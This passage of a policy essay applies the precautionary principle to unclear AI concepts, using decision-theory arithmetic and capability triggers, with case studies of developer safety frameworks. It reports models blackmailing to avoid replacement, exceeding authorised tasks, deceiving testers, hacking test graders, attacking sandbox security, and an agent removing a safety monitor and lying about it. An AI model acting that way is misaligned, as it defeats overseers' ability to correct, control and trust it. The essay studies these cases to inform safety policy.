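Another approach is to apply caution to the unclear concept itself. The philosophers Deryck Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson, developing an ethical theory by Alan Gewirth, argue that if we don't know whether something is an agent, we should treat it as one unless doing so creates a greater risk of harm to another agent. Gewirth argued that any agent must value its own freedom and wellbeing, because it needs them to act, and must therefore respect those of all other agents.

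The rule could seem to fit AI well. In tests by the AI company Anthropic, models from several developers sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated workplaces when they faced replacement. Someone who doubted that these models really had goals could still treat them as if they did.

But treating a system as an agent could call for opposite precautions. If we are worried about what the system might do to us, we should restrict it and make sure we can switch it off, but if we are worried about what we might do to it, we should respect its freedom, which could include not switching it off. The advice to "assume that it has goals, to be safe" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't specify which harm to guard against.

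Beyleveld and Pattinson's exception helps because it allows people to shut down a possible agent that threatens definite agents. A less drastic measure would be better if it protected people equally well. The decision still depends on how dangerous the system is, which we can investigate without assuming that it is an agent.

### AI consciousness and the probability threshold

Precaution on behalf of AI systems raises a harder version of this problem. McClelland (2026) assumes in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* that a being's interests matter morally if and only if it is sentient, meaning it has conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Treating sentient machines as mere tools could cause suffering on an industrial scale, while protecting machines that feel nothing would waste resources that could have helped people or animals.

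One response is to take relatively undemanding precautions for any AI whose probability of sentience is above a threshold. McClelland objects that estimates of this probability have a large margin of error, because researchers disagree about what counts as evidence of consciousness and whether the evidence they use for animals applies to machines. We cannot confidently apply the rule to a system if the margin of error spans the threshold. He doubts that the estimates will improve much, because nobody can explain scientifically why any physical process is conscious.

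He finds the same weakness in proposals to avoid building any AI whose consciousness is uncertain. Some people are confident that current language models are not conscious and others lack that confidence, so they disagree about which systems the proposals cover.

McClelland's solution is to ask about valence, the positive or negative quality of a mental state. Sharks lack the cells needed to distinguish colours, so we can conclude, without knowing whether sharks are conscious, that they don't experience colour. Similarly, if an AI has no states that *would* feel good or bad if it were conscious, it isn't sentient. He recommends not building AI systems that do have such states. This could mean giving up a great deal if advanced AI turns out to need them, but he says it is up to critics to show that it does.

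Valence is also hard to assess, because a language model that responds as if it had preferences might have learned to do so from human writing, or might be playing a character that has them. McClelland accepts this, but expects ordinary research to reduce the uncertainty about valence, though it cannot do so for consciousness.

His objection to the threshold is weaker than it looks, because a rule can say what to do when the range of estimates falls on both sides of it. Suppose that precautions begin at a 5% probability of sentience, and that the evidence allows anything from 0.1% to 30%. One rule could require precautions unless we are confident that the probability is below 5%, and another could require them only if we are confident that it is above 5%. The first requires precautions here, and the second does not. One useful meaning of "burden of proof" is which of these rules applies.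 If the ranges are wide enough, the more cautious rule will cover an enormous number of machines, and the burden of even minor precautions will add up.

Consciousness also differs from goals in that a complete record of a machine's computations might leave us unsure whether it was conscious, even if we all meant the same thing by the word. Imagining such a record therefore won't always show whether we are unsure because the concept is unclear or because we don't know some fact. And we can't just drop the word "conscious", because on McClelland's view consciousness is part of what makes a machine's interests matter.

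We can assess the danger to humans without using the concept of "goals", because a system that gets around people's attempts to stop it is dangerous whether or not anything inside it counts as a goal. McClelland's method is still useful for ruling systems out. On any reading of "goal", an AI that can't carry out a plan lasting more than a minute won't take over the world by planning.

### Versions that can still guide decisions about AI

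The Rio version of the precautionary principle is useful against critics who demand proof, but not against those who ask what the claim means. "Lack of full scientific certainty" refers to missing evidence, not a missing definition. Supporters of a precaution have to restate the danger clearly before they can fairly accuse their critics of using uncertainty as an excuse.

Restating the harm more precisely makes Gardiner's and Sunstein's versions of the precautionary principle harder to apply, because both are for cases in which people have no usable probabilities. Once the question is whether developers will build the strong kind of AI, the evidence in the example supports a range of 2% to 40%. That range is imprecise, but a rule that considers only the worst outcome would treat it the same as a range of 0.002% to 0.04%. Taleb's version has a similar fault if suspicion is enough to trigger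 it, though his reasoning about repeated risks is a good argument for a risk budget.

Steel's version handles poorly defined harm best, because it requires people to state their target, what evidence would be enough and whether the remedy could cause the same harm. People who disagree about "goals" could use it together if they described the systems they feared by how those systems behave. They could use it to find the consistent precaution that sacrifices least, but they would still have to decide how much safety is worth if that precaution meant giving up 2 units and the expected loss was somewhere between 0.69 and 4.3.

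## Clarifying the concept, waiting, and acting on observable signs

A regulator who can't decide whether the precaution is worth 2 units could try to find out more before choosing, though how much this would help depends on what they learn.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the regulator could learn in advance which kind of AI people will build. If it is the strong kind, going ahead means an expected loss of 10 units, so the regulator would pay 2 for the precaution. If it is the weak kind, the expected loss is only 0.5, so the regulator would go ahead. With a 10% credence in the strong kind, the expected loss is now:

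0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.65

Without the answer, the best choice was to go ahead, with an expected loss of 1.45. The answer is therefore worth 0.80 units, which decision theorists call its value of information.

All of this value comes from the chance that the answer will change the decision. If people are going to build the weak kind, the regulator would have gone ahead anyway, so the answer saves nothing. If they are going to build the strong kind, the answer changes the decision and saves 8 units. A 10% chance of saving 8 units is worth 0.80 units.

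The answer is worth most when the decision is close. It is worth 0.16 units to someone with a 2% credence in the strong kind and about 1.26 units to someone at the break-even credence of 16%. It is worth 0.90 units to someone at 40%, who would otherwise take the precaution and might learn that it is unnecessary.

Real tests give less certain answers. For someone who starts at 10%, a result justifies the precaution only if it is at least about 1.7 times as likely with the strong kind as with the weak kind. If none of a test's possible results reaches that ratio, running the test can't improve this decision.

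Settling the meaning of "goals" doesn't improve it either. Suppose philosophers rule that Ben is right and only the strong kind of AI has goals. Anna's credence that advanced AI will have goals drops from 100% to 10%, but she still puts the risk of catastrophe at 1.45% and still goes ahead. A ruling in her favour wouldn't change Ben's decision either.

Clearing up a confusion can be worth something, though. The person who multiplied Anna's 100% by Ben's 10% expected to lose 10 units and would have spent 2 units on the precaution. Explaining the mistake saves that person 0.55 units. Correcting the opposite mistake, which gave a risk estimate of about 0.15%, saves nothing because someone who made it would have gone ahead anyway.

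Research on the concept can also lead to a useful test. People trying to define "goal" might discover a feature that distinguishes the strong kind of AI from the weak kind early in training, and a reliable test for it would be worth up to 0.80 units. They could use the test even if they never agreed on the definition.

### When waiting keeps a choice open

Suppose the regulator will know in a year which kind of AI a new system is. It could hold the system back until then. If the delay loses 0.2 units of benefits, the total expected loss is 0.85, which is still lower than 1.45. The benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more is called option value.

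Another way to wait is to release the system now and add the precaution later if it turns out to be necessary. This avoids the cost of the delay, but by then it may be too late to remove some of the danger, perhaps because the system has copied itself or because businesses can't function without it. If 30% of the danger from the strong kind can no longer be removed after a year, the expected loss is:

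0.1 × (3 + 2) + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95

Holding the system back is better in this case. If only 10% of the danger became permanent, the loss would be 0.75 and releasing the system first would be better. People on opposite sides of the AI debate can therefore both recommend waiting for more evidence, with one side meaning that the system should be held back in the meantime and the other that it should be released.

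Waiting has no option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. It can also remove a choice, for example if a less careful competitor releases a similar system during the delay. Precautions can remove choices too, so a temporary delay is usually better than a permanent ban if both would protect people equally well during the investigation.

### Triggers instead of definitions

People who have to act before they agree on a definition can use a trigger, which is an observation paired with an action they have chosen in advance. For example, a riverside town might agree to evacuate when the water reaches four metres on a gauge. Residents who disagree about whether a waterlogged field counts as a flood can still agree on the gauge reading. Similarly, Anna and Ben could agree not to release any AI system that, in more than one in a thousand trials, keeps working on a task after people tell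 it to stop.

OpenAI has used triggers since December 2023, when it first published its Preparedness Framework. The framework assigns levels such as "High" and "Critical" to dangerous abilities and requires safeguards at each. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the Critical level in cybersecurity:

- The model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
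- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone tells it only what the attack should achieve.

Both conditions concern what a model can do, so nobody needs a theory of machine goals to apply them. But "many" and "hardened" are vague, and it is unclear how new an attack has to be.

### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code. OpenAI would classify it as High in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) concedes that the company had no "definitive evidence" of this, but the company treated the system as High and called the decision precautionary. According to Fortune (2025), the safeguards included refusing prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon and sending suspicious requests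 to experts for review.

OpenAI's tests give only a lower bound on what a system can do, because better prompting or further training might reveal more. A developer who waited for a definitive result would therefore tend to act late. NTI's *Risky Business* recommends the decision not to wait for proof as a model for other developers.

However, this approach makes the label less informative. OpenAI used almost the same words about gpt-5-thinking, a later model. If a developer treats model after model as High because it can't rule that out, the label no longer shows which of them have helped novices in tests.

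OpenAI faced a similar decision about Astra, a model it was still developing in August 2026. On 7 August, it announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and started monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. These steps were expensive. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered.

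By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, possibly because its training data contained some of the answers. OpenAI then built a test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, during which Astra discovered and used two unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

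Those results are alarming. Whether they amount to exploits in "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, and OpenAI made that judgement itself. Fortunately, it mattered less than the earlier decision to add controls while the answer was uncertain. The company could have relaxed those controls if the later tests had been reassuring, but it could not have undone an attack.

OpenAI planned to release Astra soon, even though the model was at the Critical level, because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It planned to give more limited access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The threshold for Critical was fairly precise, but the standard for safeguards was vague, so two people could agree that Astra was Critical and still disagree about whether its safeguards were sufficient.

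Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without checking with the user. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

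These tests come closer than a test of hacking ability to separating the strong and weak kinds of AI. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the new model was better at finishing tasks instead of giving up early. Jain described how hard it is to get an agent to push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted limits. Developers want persistence, so they can't simply set a trigger for it. They have to decide which obstacles the user would want the system to respect, and that can be unclear too.

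In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI could therefore still release an improved version.

### When competitors don't wait

A trigger is useful only if people carry out the action they agreed on. The AI company Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

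This change has some merit. If a less careful company would build the same system a few weeks later, pausing alone might not keep the choice open for anyone. But every company can make that argument about the others, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause. "Significant lead" is also vague, and a company that wants to continue has a reason to interpret it in its own favor.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced its training pause in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. By 30 November, Anthropic had changed course. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that no incident or credible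 concern about one had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* explains that six weeks is a real sacrifice because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on future models. Outsiders with access to the company's records could check this promise more easily than a promise to be careful. But a fixed wait has option value only if what Anthropic learns in those 14 days could persuade it to wait longer. The January date is more flexible, since Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress. Outsiders may find it hard to tell, though, whether the company should have been satisfied.

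OpenAI has complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it proposes that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and go beyond each one only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. Shared thresholds would make waiting less of a disadvantage for each company, but they require a measure that all developers can use.

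### METR's three figures

One candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure it for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI developed before Astra. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had previously tested with the same software. For example, the model hid code in a draft submission to reveal the tests METR would use to mark its work.

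METR's estimate depended on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

The intervals are wide because there is too little data. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long ones. More long tasks would narrow the intervals but would not determine which row to use, because that depends on what people want the number to represent.

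METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using disallowed methods, instead of solving the task as expected. Someone measuring how much honest programming a model can do should count cheating as failure, but someone worried about a system getting past restrictions has less reason to, because finding a hidden answer can take considerable skill. If new safeguards were required at a time horizon of 40 hours, the estimate in the first row would not trigger them, but the other two would.

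METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still concluded from other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. So an unclear measure need not prevent a decision if there is enough other evidence. But a rule that relied on the time horizon alone would have to specify before the test how to count cheating, because afterwards everyone would know which method gave the result they preferred.

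### When a precise trigger misses the harm

A measure can be precise and still have only a loose connection with danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor AI systems.

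The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives some of the scores, which OpenAI calculated on a logarithmic scale using its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been giving its models. Pachocki admits that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to particular tasks, and that letting a model reason in writing before it answers increases its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that people need better ways to track AI progress and calls perplexity a good candidate. But a limit based on perplexity alone could miss improvements from written reasoning, and it could not distinguish the strong kind of AI from an equally intelligent system of the weak kind.

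The attack on Hugging Face shows that harm can occur below a threshold. The agents that broke into the company's systems had not reached the highest risk level in OpenAI's framework. Astra, the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical in cybersecurity, played no part in the attack. OpenAI later acknowledged that it needed a broader approach than its current framework.

Tests of behaviour can miss things too. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment, along with tempting chances to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra could have been much better behaved, or it could have learned to avoid detection. METR had raised the second possibility in June, when it warned that it might become *more* concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies.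 According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. This incident doesn't show that Astra had recognised the earlier tests, but it does show that a score of zero didn't prove good behaviour.

None of this means that people should give up on triggers, since even an unreliable one can be useful. In the AI example, suppose a trigger goes off for 80% of strong systems and, by mistake, for 10% of weak ones. If the regulator takes the precaution whenever it goes off, the expected loss is:

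0.1 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) + 0.9 × (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.945

This trigger misses one strong system in five but provides more than 60% of the value of a perfect answer. Even if it detected only 20% of strong systems, it would be slightly better than no trigger.

People may trust a trigger that has stopped working, and this does most harm to those who would otherwise have been cautious. Suppose strong systems learn to recognise the test, so that it never detects them. Without any test, a regulator with a 20% credence in the strong kind would have taken the precaution, for a loss of 2 units. If the regulator instead waits for the trigger, the expected loss rises to 2.52.

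A trigger should therefore be enough to require a precaution, but developers should be able to take one even when no trigger has been met. The riverside town should still evacuate if the gauge reads only three metres but somebody sees the dam upstream giving way. Developers need the same freedom to act on evidence that nobody anticipated. A company can abuse this freedom by falsely citing caution when its product isn't ready or it has fallen behind, so it should publish the evidence for its decision whenever that is safe.
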